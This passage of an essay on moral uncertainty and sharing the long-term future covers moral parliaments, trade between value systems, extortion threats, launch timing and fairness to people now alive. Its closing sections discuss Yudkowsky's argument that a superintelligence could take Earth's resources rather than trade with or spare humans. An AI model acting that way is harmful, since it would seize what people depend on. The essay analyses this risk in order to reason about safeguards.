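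Suppose 10% of the delegates care only about existing people and 90% hold the total view. If each group votes for its favourite, Shulman and Bostrom's policy A has a 10% chance of being chosen and B has a 90% chance. Suppose also that each group values its favourite at 1 and the other group's at 0.

| | If each group votes for its favourite | If everyone votes for C |
|---|---|---|
| Value to delegates for existing people | 0.1 | 0.9 |
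| Value to total-view delegates | 0.9 | 0.9999 |

Both groups do better by agreeing on C as long as the delegates for existing people hold between 0.01% and 90% of the seats, so the result hardly depends on how confident anyone is in either theory. This is an advantage over a weighted sum, where the result depends on the units.

The drawback is that the parliament ignores how much is at stake for one theory compared with another. With only two options and nothing else to trade, the total-view delegates can't gain influence by pointing out that a quadrillion lives depend on the vote. Some people will see this as protection against fanaticism, while others will think it disregards the strongest argument on one side. The rules are also incomplete. Bostrom called the model "a kind of metaphor" that was not literally correct, and he left much of it undetermined, including how the delegates may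 bargain. If they can threaten one another, the outcome may depend on who makes the worst threats.

### Trade and threats

If real people with different values can trade, an imaginary parliament isn't necessary. Forethought gives the example of a multimillionaire who wants every Roman coin with Julius Caesar's portrait. He can buy most of them with a tiny share of the world's wealth, because the owners would rather have his money. Similarly, a small group of total utilitarians might end up with all the other galaxies if the majority wanted only a common-sense utopia in the Milky Way. Superintelligence could help by finding such deals and making contracts impossible to break.

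Sometimes both sides can use the same resources. If one group values only bliss and another mainly values wisdom, they could create a society of beings who are both blissful and wise. Each group would get more of what it values than if they each took half the galaxies.

Trade helps least when both sides want as many resources as possible and have very specific uses for them. Two people who want to fill space with worship of different gods agree about almost everything, but they have little to offer each other, and both would gain more from trading with an environmentalist. Similarly, a hedonist and someone who wants the greatest possible amount of knowledge would compete for every galaxy. Two end-state objectives can therefore be harder to reconcile than an end-state objective and the welfare of people alive today.

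Great wealth could make this conflict more common. Once people have satisfied their ordinary wants, they will spend what is left on wants that never level off, and these needn't be altruistic. Billionaires give about $50 billion a year to charity, roughly 6% of what their wealth would earn at a 5% return. This gives little reason to expect that wealth alone will make people who own galaxies generous, though it isn't strong evidence about them.

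Bargaining also creates opportunities for extortion. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat vast numbers of them unless an animal lover hands over resources. The threat works because the other person cares, so the most compassionate groups may lose the most. MacAskill calculates the loss if people devote 1% of all resources to carrying out such threats. If good and bad count equally, the value of the future falls from 1 to $0.99 - 0.01 = 0.98$. If bad counts a hundred times as much as good, the result is $0.99 - 1 = -0.01$, so the future has negative value. With his own tentative weight of four to ten, the value would be between 0.95 and 0.89.

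Forethought doubts that everyone would agree on a legal system that reliably prevented threats, though banning them is an obvious solution. Existing laws against blackmail cover only some ways of making others worse off. Shulman and Bostrom would make preventing extreme suffering part of any compromise, even if it left humans somewhat worse off. This seems right because humanity can flourish without creating such misery, which is terrible on most views.

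Despite these problems, Forethought considers trade the most promising route to a mostly great future. Partly because of arguments like these, MacAskill raised his estimate of how good the future will be if humanity survives, from less than 1% to 5–10% of what it could be.

### What can't be divided

People with different objectives can each have their own galaxy, but they have to share one launch date for the same superintelligence. A date between the ones they prefer can still be a decent compromise. In the worked example with a 20% starting risk, waiting ten years lowers existing people's life expectancy by about 9% and raises civilisation's chance of survival from about 81% to 92%.

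Compensating people for a longer wait is harder. An AI's designers could promise them more stars, but someone who already expects a dozen gains little from another dozen, and someone who dies before the launch gains nothing. People's wants are quickly satisfied, which makes space easy to divide but also a poor way to compensate them for delay. Medicine that kept people alive during the wait would be a much better offer.

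The risk of extinction can't be confined to the people who accept it. Bostrom and colleagues describe a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI but is exposed to the danger like everyone else. They argue that fairness entitles her to a share of the benefits if things go well. She should get one, but it won't help her if things go badly, and it does nothing for the generations who would then never exist. Their goals for good policy include both fast progress and safety. They say that how to weigh an eventual good future against benefits that arrive in time for people now alive depends on the values of whoever is deciding.

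Dividing up space fails as a compromise when people object to what others do with their share. Ann wants distant galaxies left untouched, so hedonium in Bob's galaxy is a loss to her even if she never sees it. In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse contrasts people who think a great future must stay recognisably human with those who think it must belong to radically different successors. He sees some room for trade between them. Giving each group its own region would satisfy someone who wants humanity to continue *somewhere*, but not someone who thinks a universe run mostly by AIs would be empty of value and wants humans to settle it instead. A majority could also ban what a minority values most, as many rich countries ban psychedelic drugs.

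### Those with nothing to offer

All these bargains assume that each side has some influence. Yudkowsky argues in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* against the idea that a superintelligence will leave people alone because they need so little. Earth intercepts about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is about $77, and he won't necessarily give you $77 just because he can easily afford it.

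Trade wouldn't necessarily save humanity. Economists since Ricardo have shown that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. But the theorem compares trading with not trading, and a superintelligence could also take what it wants. Even if it did trade, human work might not earn enough to live on, just as horses could still work after cars arrived but their work wasn't always worth the cost of their hay.

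Yudkowsky's argument is convincing against anyone who relies only on the size of space to keep people safe. It doesn't show that an AI designed to reserve a galaxy for people would take that galaxy anyway. But the reserve has to be part of the AI's objective, since an AI that maximised only total welfare would take the Milky Way too. If designers can make an AI care about people at all, the universe needn't be large for people to survive. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need about 800 gigawatts, a small fraction of the sunlight that reaches Earth.

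The best time to agree on shares is before anyone knows who will control the first superintelligence. Bostrom and colleagues compare such an agreement to insurance. Most people would rather be certain of controlling their own life than have a 10% chance of controlling ten people's lives and a 90% chance of controlling none. Whoever wins control no longer needs the insurance. But future generations and digital minds can't bargain before they exist, so even under an early agreement they will get a share only if someone who can bargain cares enough to ask for it.
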